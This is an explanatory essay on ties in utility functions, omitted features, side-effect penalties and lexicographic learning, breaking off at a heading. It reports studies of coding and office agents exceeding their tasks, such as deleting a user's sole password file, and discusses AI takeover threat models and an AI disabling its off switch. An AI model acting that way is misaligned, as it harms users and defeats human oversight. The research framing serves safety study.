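An agent that is indifferent between two options still has to choose one, and choosing takes time. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no continuous physical process can guarantee to make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuous quantity.

Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let the donkey start at x, somewhere between them. Write Aₜ(x) for its position after time t. A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so

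Aₜ(0) = 0 and Aₜ(1) = 1.

If the laws of physics make the donkey's position at time t, Aₜ(x), a continuous function of its starting point x, then Aₜ(x) must take every value between 0 and 1 as x moves from one bale to the other. So from some starting points, the donkey is still between the bales at time t. By continuity, these starting points include a whole interval. The argument works for any t, including times by which the donkey would have starved.

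This argument doesn't depend on the donkey's preferences, so a strict ranking doesn't protect the donkey. Suppose it prefers the nearer bale, and the left one when the distances are equal. It is never indifferent between the bales, but it still has to work out which side of the midpoint it is on, and from some starting points that takes too long.

The emergency rules people often suggest, such as going left when undecided, don't solve the problem, because the donkey then has to decide whether it is undecided, which is another discrete decision based on a continuous quantity. Random disturbances don't guarantee a decision either. Lamport agrees that they can stop us from starving the donkey on purpose, just as vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge. But the donkey could still starve by accident, because if the ball starts in a random position, vibrations are as likely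 to keep it on the edge as to knock it off. Lamport believes the principle also holds in quantum physics, but he finds that case less clear and says he has no general argument for it.

A long delay is usually very unlikely, which is why we don't see donkeys starve between two bales of hay. In a note on *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport recalls a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two nearly equal alternatives. Its formula fitted the data perfectly and gave an infinite time for exact equality, but the author drew a curve with a finite peak and never mentioned the infinity.

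Short delays in deciding can matter when there is a deadline. A driver at an unguarded railway crossing must decide whether to cross before the train comes. If the driver decides by a continuous process, then for some arrival times the car will be on the track when the train gets there. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road is safer, because they can stop first and then take as long as they need to choose left or right.

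The same problem arises in computers when a signal arrives from a device that runs on its own clock, and the computer has to decide whether the signal came before or after a given instruction. Usually either answer will do, but the circuit can get stuck in between, at 2.5 volts when 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes". Some parts of the machine may then read the voltage as a "no" and others as a "yes". Lamport says that engineers overlooked this for years because they didn't believe their circuits could produce an in-between value. Modern machines allow extra time for the decision, for example by responding after the third following instruction instead of the current one. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short wait makes the chance of failure negligible.

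The robot can compare two numbers in its memory on schedule, even if they are equal, because each stored bit has a voltage in one of two separate ranges. Lamport's principle applies earlier, when the robot's sensors turn a continuous quantity such as distance or brightness into bits.

### Equal worlds, unequal actions

So far the robot's actions have tied, but usually only the worlds do. Suppose the robot has a careless route that delivers the parcel with probability 0.99 and always breaks the vase, and a careful route that delivers with probability 0.98 and always spares it. The expected utilities are

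careless: 0.99 × 10 = 9.9
careful: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

The robot takes the careless route and breaks the vase, even though the two worlds with a delivered parcel have exactly equal utility. The careless route is the only best action, so the robot doesn't need a tie-breaking rule for actions. A designer who hoped that the robot would spare the vase "all else being equal" will be disappointed, because the routes differ in more than whether the vase breaks.

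Because the function has only the values 10 and 0, any difference in the probability of delivery, even one in a billion, outweighs the vase and everything else the function leaves out. A bonus for an intact vase would change the robot's choice here only if it were more than 0.1. The bonus of 0.001 considered earlier would give the careful route an expected utility of only 9.801.

A robot that has to estimate its chances of success will rarely rate two routes as exactly equal, even if they are equally reliable. Suppose it tries each route 100 times, and each has a true success rate of 90%. The two success counts will match only about 9% of the time. More data makes a tie less likely, and with 10,000 trials of each route the counts will match only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, sampling error makes one route look better, and a robot that takes its estimates at face value will choose that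 route.

A cap on utility creates a huge number of tied worlds, but an agent may not stop when it reaches the cap. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Let its utility be 1 if there are at least a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. All worlds with at least a million paperclips then tie, whether the AI switches itself off afterwards or fills the planet with machines for counting them.

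But the AI can't be certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted or its sensors may be faulty. Suppose it puts the probability of success at 0.999, and another check, including replacing any missing paperclips, would raise this to 0.9999. Checking is then worth more than stopping, so it checks. The next check might add 0.00009, and the one after that 0.000009. The gains shrink but stay positive, because a sensible reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. Making spare paperclips also helps, in case some of the first million don't count.

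The cap changes some of the AI's decisions. It prefers a 99.99% chance of a million paperclips to a 99% chance of a trillion, whereas an AI that wanted as many as possible would choose the trillion. But to make the AI stop checking, the designer has to penalise further checks. If each check lowers utility by 0.0001, the AI makes the first check, which gains 0.0009, but not the second, which would gain only 0.00009. The penalty has to cover whatever the designer wants the AI to use sparingly. If it covers only time, the AI may use a great deal of electricity to check faster.

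### Ties in software

Limited precision might also stop the AI by creating a tie between checking again and stopping. Suppose each check divides the chance of failure by ten. After 14 checks, the chance of failure is 10⁻¹⁷, and in the 64-bit format described earlier, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ rounds to exactly 1. Another check can't raise the stored probability, so the two options tie. If the program stored the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, it could represent far smaller numbers and would keep checking for much longer.

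The program's choice at such a tie usually depends on a detail that its author may not have thought about. A typical program goes through a list of actions, keeps the best one so far, and replaces it only when it finds one with a strictly higher value, so it returns the first of the tied actions. If the author writes "greater than or equal to" instead of "greater than", it returns the last. Python's built-in max function and the argmax function in the numerical library NumPy both return the first.

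If the robot's list has the short route before the long one, the robot will take the short route on every trip and break the vase on 30% of them. If the list is in the opposite order, perhaps because somebody sorted the routes by name, the robot will take the long route and never break the vase. An observer comparing two robots, one with each list, might conclude that one is reckless and the other careful, although their utility functions are the same.

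Rounding can also break a tie, as it did between 0.1 + 0.2 and 0.3. If the program calculates expected utilities, both routes come out at exactly 9. But if it compares only the chances of delivery, 0.6 + 0.3 comes out slightly below 0.9, so the robot always takes the long route, wherever that route is in the list.

### Near-ties in language models

In everyday use, rounding settles near-ties between a language model's options. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. This is the same operation a utility maximiser performs, taking the largest number in a list, although the probabilities are not utilities.

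In practice, a language model at temperature zero often gives different outputs for the same prompt. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, reported giving the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

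The differences come from rounding, which can make a total depend on the order of the additions, as in the robot's parcel count. In one demonstration, He and colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum was zero, but the computer produced 102 different answers. Thinking Machines found that the order changes because a server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave identical results. The model's answer about where Feynman was born can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

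Rounding errors are small, so they can change the top token only if the two leading candidates are almost equally probable. The split of 992 to 8 therefore probably reflects how often the server ran batches of different sizes. It doesn't mean that the model gave Queens 124 times the probability. After the texts first differ, later near-ties can split them further.

When He and colleagues made the order of additions independent of the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. With this change, a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on the same method in another system and reduced the average slowdown to 34.35%. The fix makes the model's picks repeatable, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer one wording to the other.

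A language model can also face a tie when its task is to choose among equivalent options. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can choose at random in such cases. In one experiment, a model had to guard four servers by inspecting one of them on each request. They told the model that an attacker would adapt to its habits and that each server should have an equal chance of inspection. They made 1,024 independent calls to each of three Gemini models. If a guard inspects each server a quarter of the time, an attack on any of them succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who chose the server a model inspected least would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time, because each model inspected that server in at most 3.4% of the calls.

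The models had similar trouble with numbers. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3 for a random number from 1 to 100 with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, it always answered 42. The order of the options in the prompt also affected the models' choices. Given the list "left, right, up, down, fire", a model seemed to favour "up", but when "up" and "down" came first, it tended to pick "left" and "right". Changing the temperature didn't remove the biases.

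Some of the bias seems to come from the later stages of training. Gu and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models gave to the digits 0 to 9 as their first token. The reasoning version of OLMo3-7B gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%. In the base version, which had not gone through the later training, every digit got between 5% and 14%.

These experiments can't show whether a 69% probability of choosing the digit 3 reflects a preference. The models were told to choose evenly, and they had nothing to gain from any particular digit. One could test for a preference by making an alternative slightly better, for example by telling the model that a 5 would earn the user an extra dollar. If the model then always picked 5, its earlier lean towards 3 would be a habit of picking, like always taking the first item in a list, rather than a preference.

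The models do much better when the randomness comes from outside. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt and asked for a digit based on it. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more converted the number to a digit without detectable bias. Letting a model write and run its own code was less reliable, because the program often started from the same state on every call and produced the same number. The results improved when the prompt told the model to set the starting state from something that changes, such as the current time, although some models didn't always follow the instruction.

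## Finding ties the designer did not intend

The designer can fix the tie between an intact and a broken vase because somebody noticed it. Many ties go unnoticed because designers create them by leaving things out. If worlds differ in two features, a and b, and the designer writes a utility function that depends only on a, then worlds that differ only in b have exactly equal utility, even if the designer meant to deal with b later.

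This would do little harm if the agent left b alone. But pursuing a often changes b, and the agent will accept any change in b for the smallest gain in a, just as the robot broke the vase to raise its expected utility from 9.8 to 9.9. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If giving up a little b yields a little more a, giving up more b usually yields more a, and the agent has no reason to stop before b runs out. A car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible would drive at its top speed, even if that harmed the passengers.

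### Dividing ten units between two goods

Suppose people value √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts they have of two goods. An agent starts with five units of each good and can divide the ten units between them differently, but its designer has told it only about a.

| a | b | Agent's utility, √a | Value to people, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.45 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
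| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The agent moves everything to a, and the value to people falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Most of the loss comes at the end, because each unit of b matters more to people as b becomes scarcer. The first unit the agent moves lowers the value by only 0.02, while the last lowers it by 0.84. A short trial could therefore miss the problem. If people had started with one unit of a and nine of b, a trial might have looked like a success, since the value would have risen from 4 to 4.47 before it began to fall.

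Even a rough weight for b prevents most of the damage. If the designer gives b half its correct weight, so that the agent maximizes √a + 0.5√b, the agent chooses 8 units of a and 2 of b, which is worth 4.24 to people. With a tenth of the correct weight, the result is worth only 3.46.

Russell wrote "often", and some writers think even that is too strong. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that an agent may not need unusual values of the other variables to reach its goal. That is true when the goods don't compete. If a and b came from separate supplies, the agent would have no reason to touch b. *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that extreme values are likely only when the agent knows its environment perfectly. But uncertainty makes an agent careful only about things that might lower its own utility, so it doesn't protect b. Suppose each unit taken from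 b has a 10% chance of vanishing instead of turning into a. The agent still takes them all, because losing a unit of b doesn't lower its utility.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, generalise this example to any number of features. Their model assumes the following:

- The world has L attributes, and people's utility U is continuous and rises with each of them.
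- Resources are limited. A world s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum.
- The robot's utility function is continuous and rises with each attribute it includes, but it includes fewer than L.
- The robot changes the world gradually until its own utility is as high as it can get, or keeps raising it without limit.

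If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's utility function provably ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could increase its utility by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the function includes.

This alone doesn't show that people are worse off. To show that, the main theorem uses a condition called compactness, which says that for every number u, the feasible worlds worth at least u to people form a closed and bounded set. (Feasibility here depends only on the cost, not on the minimums.) Roughly, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either infeasible or worth less than u. Under this condition, for any u, people's utility eventually falls to u or below if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if such losses are guaranteed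 for every incomplete function of this kind, the condition must hold.

In the example with ten units, the loss stops at 3.16 because b can't go below zero, but savings can, because people can borrow. Suppose people's utility is −e⁻ᵃ − e⁻ᵇ, so that debt quickly becomes terrible, and a + b can't exceed 10. Five of each gives people a utility of about −0.01. If the lowest possible b is −5, the agent chooses a = 15 and b = −5, and people's utility is about −148. If b can fall to −10, their utility is about −22,000.

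Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a service that recommends content. Its designer cares equally about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four scores can't add up to more than 100. When the robot optimises any two attributes, total utility rises at first and later falls. Total utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute scores 5. Maximising the sum of just two attributes gives about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.1.

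In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth accepts the first result but has two objections to the compactness condition. First, the condition doesn't guarantee a loss from where people are now, because the omitted attribute's minimum may be too high. In one of his examples, an agent that is told about only one of two attributes lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25, but if people had started at 4, the same outcome would have been an improvement. Second, the condition rules out every utility function with a lower limit, although neglecting an attribute can do harm even when utility has such a limit.

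Neth suggests a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum now and every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, the robot will eventually leave people worse off than they are now, because it drives omitted attributes to their minimums. The ten units satisfy this condition when people start with five of each, because without any b their utility is at most 3.16. Neth's result is about the long run, however, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the loss will come.

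### Harmless omissions

Leaving out a feature does no harm if nobody cares about it, as with the paint on the hallway walls, or if the agent can't affect it. It can also be harmless when people would want the agent to sacrifice the feature anyway. In another of Neth's examples, people value x + 2y, the total of x and y can't exceed 5, and the agent is told only about y. It puts everything into y, which is what people would have chosen.

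Omitting attributes is also safe if the robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that any gain in the robot's utility is then an equal gain for people, as long as the designer has valued the included attributes correctly at those levels. But this can leave the robot with little to do. If it may not reduce b below five, it can't increase a either. It is also hard to tell a robot to preserve the omitted attributes when nobody knows what they are.

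They also consider replacing the robot's function at regular intervals with one that covers what people care about most at the time. This helps if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Neth objects that the designer would have to measure the attributes that were left out because they were hard to measure. He finds it more realistic to stop the agent when things seem to be getting worse and then write a better function. That requires only a rough sense of whether things are getting better or worse, but the agent must let people stop it.

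### An AI that places no value on people

The omitted feature could be people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that an AI's indifference would not protect people. Soares explains the argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, quoting Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need not hate you, because "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

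Soares answers that such an AI can take energy from Earth as well as from the far larger supplies elsewhere. If it places no value on living things, its only consideration is whether the biosphere yields more energy than it takes to collect. It might also kill everyone indirectly, by using up the Sun's light. And people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so removing them might be easier than guarding against a rival.

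In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would add between a trillionth and a billionth to an AI's resources. Keeping Earth habitable might slow its expansion by about a month, and a powerful AI could guard against human resistance with very little effort. Because the AI would gain so little, even a slight preference for or against human survival would be enough to decide whether people live. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on all sorts of goals, including protecting creatures they mostly don't care about.

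To compare the two positions, suppose the AI's utility is its share of all the resources it could obtain, plus an amount w if people survive. Sparing people costs it a share c. It spares them if

w > c.

Soares's argument assumes that w is exactly 0 and c is positive, so it doesn't matter how small c is. Christiano assumes that c is at most about a billionth, so any w above that is enough.

The two sides mostly agree on how little an AI would give up by sparing humanity. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight, which is within Christiano's range. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* also estimates that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth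 of long-run resources. The comparison with Arnault shows that people don't give money away just because they can afford to, but it leaves open whether an AI would have some small reason to spare Earth.

The main disagreement is therefore about w. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 5* argues that AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. Soares thinks that giving an AI a small, lasting concern for people is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like people, but he expects it to satisfy that concern with redesigned replacements. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that he knows of no convincing model of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care at all.

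A utility function written by hand can easily satisfy Soares's premise, since leaving people out makes w exactly 0. Christiano's doubt is stronger for a trained system, because nobody writes down its preferences. Christiano's argument also depends on an AI giving up very little by sparing people. If several AIs are fighting each other, he says, being a few days faster could win one of them a much larger share, so it would give up much more by sparing people. He considers such a conflict the most likely way for humanity to die after an AI takeover, and puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths at about 50%. Soares expects one AI to win quickly, so he gives less weight to long conflicts.

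### Checking one feature at a time

A designer can look for omitted features directly:

1. List the features of the world that the people affected care about.
2. Choose a starting world and calculate its utility.
3. Change one feature, keep the rest fixed, and calculate the utility again.
4. If the utility is the same, ask people whether they regard the two worlds as equal. If they don't, the designer has found an unintended tie.

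Here is the check for the delivery robot, starting from a world where the parcel has arrived and all is well.

| Change | Robot's utility | Owner's view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel doesn't arrive | 10 → 0 | Worse | No tie |
| The vase breaks | 10 → 10 | Worse | Unintended tie |
| Delivery takes an hour instead of five minutes | 10 → 10 | Worse | Unintended tie |
| The robot leaves the front door open | 10 → 10 | Worse | Unintended tie |
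| The walls are cream instead of white | 10 → 10 | Equal | Acceptable tie |

The designer should repeat the check from several starting worlds, because a feature may matter in some and not in others. If the robot gets a bonus for an intact vase only when it delivers the parcel, a designer who checks only worlds with an undelivered parcel may wrongly conclude that the function leaves out the vase. The designer can also miss a tie. If utility stops rising with charge at 80%, someone who compares only 60% with 50% will see a difference and won't find that 95% and 85% are tied. Repeating the check takes little work, because with ten yes-or-no features each starting world needs only ten comparisons, even though there are 1,024 possible worlds.

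Some ties appear only when two features change together, such as the tie between being rich but obscure and being poor but famous. The designer can find these by changing features in pairs. The size of the difference in utility also matters, because a bonus of 0.001 for the vase would pass the check but rarely affect what the robot does.

The check can't find features that nobody listed. The designer can find some of these by running the robot in a simulation, comparing the world before and after, and asking people about every difference. This works only for features that the simulation includes.

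### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have also tried to protect omitted features without listing them by penalising an agent for changing the world more than it needs to. In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed adding a large penalty when the likely states of the world differ from those expected if the AI had never existed (cited in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell). Later methods penalise the loss of options.

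Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in 2018. For every state s, it compares how easily the agent can reach s from the current state with how easily it could have reached s from a baseline state. If R measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is

the average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

The robot then maximises its utility minus β times the penalty, where β is a weight set by the designer. Suppose the robot can carry the parcel back and forth, and can break the vase but not repair it. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all four states in the hallway. Once it has broken the vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is ½. Any β above 0.2 makes the robot choose the careful route over the careless one.

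The penalty can also discourage the task itself. If the robot couldn't take the parcel back, delivering it would rule out both undelivered states, and the penalty would be ½ even with the vase intact. With β above 20, the robot would stay at its charger.

In 2019, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation. This method gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random, and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them. If one goal is to bring the owner an intact vase, breaking the vase makes that goal unattainable, so the agent incurs a penalty. The method also penalises gains in ability, because an agent that disables its off switch can pursue most goals more successfully, and a penalty for losses alone would not cover this.

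Both methods need a baseline, and each of the usual choices has drawbacks:

- **The starting state.** The agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. If the owner wants to give the vase away, the robot may try to stop her.
- **The state the world would be in if the agent had never acted.** The agent has a reason to cancel the good it has done. If it saves a vase that would have broken, it may then break the vase to bring the world back to the baseline.
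- **Doing nothing for one step from the current state.** This removes both of those incentives, but it also gives the agent no credit for repairing damage it has already caused. If an action does its harm later, the designer has to predict its effects further ahead.

Experiments from 2018 to 2020 produced these problems in simple simulated worlds. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a person about to eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi away. In another, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell. Under the second baseline, it collected the reward and put the vase back. The one-step baseline avoided both results. Turner and colleagues' method, using the one-step baseline, behaved well in all five small grid worlds they tested. In 2020 they moved to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of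 Life, where a single random extra goal was enough to prevent many side effects while the agent still completed its tasks.

A program could list every state in the smallest of these worlds, but no program can do that for a house or a company's computer system. The penalties also depend on how the agent describes the world. If its description leaves out the vase, the agent gets no penalty for breaking it, because doing so removes no state that the agent can represent.

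### Side effects of language-model agents

People who give a language model a task mention only a few of the things they care about. The model has no written utility function to inspect, so researchers compare what it did with what the user allowed. Several groups did this in 2026 with agents that can run commands, edit files or send messages.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 7,500 trials of four agent products and six underlying models, using 500 scenarios built around harmless requests. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old file that holds the only copy of some passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords.

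Qu and colleagues also wrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether they included a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do. On matched scenarios, the coding agent Claude Code went beyond its task in none of the runs with the passage and in 17.1% of those without it. For the other models they compared, removing the passage raised the rate by at least 11.9 percentage points. The software around the model also had a large effect. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for the three more permissive products. A follow-up, *SNARE* (2026), found overstepping on 19.51% of harmless tasks, although its scenarios were designed to provoke it.

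The same problem occurs in office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. A program compared every change the models made with a list of permitted ones, and found an unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two messages fit the description. On those tasks, any change made before asking the user counted as a violation, even if the model guessed correctly. On the other tasks, 4.1% of the runs that achieved the goal also included an unauthorised change.

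DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal about 88% of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%, a difference that success rates alone would not have shown. Such changes were about twice as common when the target was part of a series or thread, or had related items in another program, as when it stood alone.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) report much higher rates in *VeriHarm-Bench*. They had a model reword each of 200 coding tasks slightly until a weaker agent completed it while also causing a specific harm. From 1,046 such cases, they kept the 150 that scored best for quality. In one, the user wants a script that adds the contents of a second file to a first, but doesn't add them again if it runs twice. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file.

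| Agent | Task completed | Completed with the harm | Completed without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Chen and colleagues selected tasks that had already led other agents to cause harm, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use. Human reviewers also checked 25 of the 150 tasks and judged 16% of those 25 invalid, for example because the supposed harm was something the user might have wanted. The results still show that stronger agents often repeat the mistakes of weaker ones, and that a test that checked only whether the task was completed would have passed almost all of these runs.

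Designers could have another AI watch for side effects, but it might miss many of them. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges reviewed agents' work on long computer tasks and classified the mistakes. GPT-5.5, the best judge at recognising bad side effects, labelled 24.1% of them correctly, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. The judges may have noticed some of the remaining side effects but given them the wrong label. Chen and colleagues instead run a fixed test for each harm, which requires no judge but detects only the harm it was written for.

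## Choosing a tie-breaking rule

Suppose the designer has found that the robot's utility function scores an intact vase and a broken one equally, and knows that the owner wants the vase intact. The robot needs a rule that takes the vase into account but still gets parcels delivered. The candidate rules behave alike when two options tie exactly, but differ when the options' utilities are close but not equal, which is far more common.

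### A second objective for exact ties

The most cautious change leaves the delivery utility alone and adds a second function, which is 1 if the vase is intact and 0 if it is broken. The robot uses the second function only when actions have exactly the same expected delivery utility. This ranking is called a lexicographic utility, and in general no single real-valued function can represent it. When the short and long routes both have an expected delivery utility of 9, the second function's expected values are 0.7 for the short route and 1 for the long one, so the robot takes the long route and the vase stays intact.

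Because this rule applies only to exact ties, it never makes the robot give up any chance of a delivery, but it also seldom changes what the robot does. The careless route is worth 9.9 and the careful one 9.8, so the robot takes the careless route and breaks the vase.

The designer could rank the vase first and the delivery second. The careful route and staying at the charger both keep the vase intact for certain, so they tie on the vase. The robot then takes the careful route because it delivers. But if the careful route had even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the vase, the robot would stay at its charger.

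In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive an order of this kind from an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery with no chance of it. An agent that accepts the axiom compares lotteries by their probability of avoiding that outcome, and uses expected utility only to break ties. Such an agent violates continuity but can satisfy the other three von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that the order suits only objectives that nobody would trade against each other, and that these may be uncommon.

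A strict order works best when the first objective has only a few possible values, because ties are then common and the second objective often affects the choice. It works badly when the first objective is a probability, because a difference in the ninth decimal place is enough to make the second objective irrelevant.

### Treating close values as tied

The designer can make the second objective matter more often by setting a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot treats any route worth at least 9.7 as tied with the careless one, so the careful route qualifies and the vase stays intact.

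*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives a similar example. An agent has three actions. Its first priority is to avoid breaking norms, and its second is to earn rewards.

| Action | Value for avoiding violations | Value for reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under the strict order, the agent chooses *a*. With a tolerance of 0.5, it chooses *c*, accepting a slight risk of a violation for 50% more reward.

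The trouble is that "within 0.2" is not transitive. Suppose the robot has three routes:

| Route | Expected delivery utility | Chance the vase survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9 | 0% |
| B | 9.75 | 50% |
| C | 9.6 | 100% |

A and B are within 0.2 of each other, and so are B and C, but A and C are 0.3 apart. If the robot compares the routes in pairs, it prefers B to A and C to B because of the vase, and A to C because of the delivery. These preferences are circular, so a trader could exploit the robot as the shop exploited the stamp collector.

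A program that keeps the best route so far and compares it with the next one can return any of the three, depending on the order of the list. It returns C if the list runs A, B, C, it returns A if the list runs C, B, A, and it returns B if the list runs A, C, B.

Comparing every route with the best one available removes the dependence on the list. The robot then keeps A and B, which are both worth at least 9.7, and takes B. But closing route A, which the robot wasn't going to use, changes its choice. The best remaining route is then B at 9.75, so C comes within the tolerance and the robot takes C. No utility function over the routes, lexicographic or otherwise, produces both choices.

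Rounding avoids this. If the robot rounds every value down to a multiple of 0.2, then 9.9 and 9.8 both become 9.8, while 9.75 and 9.6 both become 9.6. "Equal after rounding" is transitive, so the robot has a consistent ranking. The drawback is that two very close values can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, so 9.8 beats 9.79 even though it ties with 9.99.

### Lexicographic reinforcement learning

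A learning agent needs some tolerance because it works with estimates, which almost never tie. An algorithm from 1998 used a strict order. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, added a tolerance τ and extended the approach to newer learning algorithms. In the simplest version, apart from occasional random exploration, the agent chooses as follows:

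1. Keep every action whose estimated value for the first reward is within τ of the best.
2. Among those, keep every action whose value for the second reward is within τ of the best that remains, and continue down the list.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, with equal probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the agent eventually learns a policy that respects the strict order if τ is smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions. In general, nobody can know that difference in advance. Read literally, the condition also excludes exact ties, because a tie makes the smallest difference zero, but it is presumably meant to cover only actions whose values differ.

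For larger tolerances, the proven guarantee is weaker. In the long run, the agent loses at most τ/(1 − γ) of the first reward, where the discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. With τ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 20, the value of two deliveries. A tolerance that looks small in one decision can lead to a large total loss when the agent uses it at every step.

Experiments by Skalse and colleagues show the strict order's problem with small risks. In one, an agent had to cross a grid with unsafe squares, and at every step it had a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. One lexicographic agent was the safest tested but never earned reward. Two others were about as safe as two competing methods and earned more. In another experiment, a car had to cross a busy intersection. With every method, the car collided about as often as a random driver, but with several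 it learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues say that their algorithms "fail gracefully" here by pursuing the second objective when the first is too hard, but if the first objective is to avoid collisions, a designer might prefer the car to stop. The algorithms also don't guarantee safety during learning.

Later work has extended the approach. *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) lists versions for several kinds of repeated choice with unknown rewards. *LexiSafe* (2026) learns from recorded data, putting safety first and performance second, and limits how far each can fall short given enough data. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also encountered excessive caution, and suggests that its learned policies took overly cautious routes because training started from the safest policy and worked towards a balance.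 *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars that shares its title with Shakerinava and colleagues' paper, finds a strict order too rigid and lets the designer leave some objectives without a fixed priority.

Researchers have also used priorities to train language models. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the most important objective on which each of a model's answers falls short, then corrects the answer using a specialist model for that objective. If the correction works against a more important objective, the method adjusts the correction.

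*EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to propose scientific ideas, using a single reward number meant to put five primary checklist items, such as feasibility, ahead of four secondary ones. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number it meets out of all nine. By this formula, an idea that meets all nine items earns 5, while one that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. This reverses the intended priority. A designer can catch such mistakes by calculating the reward for a few extreme cases.

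### A small weight on the vase

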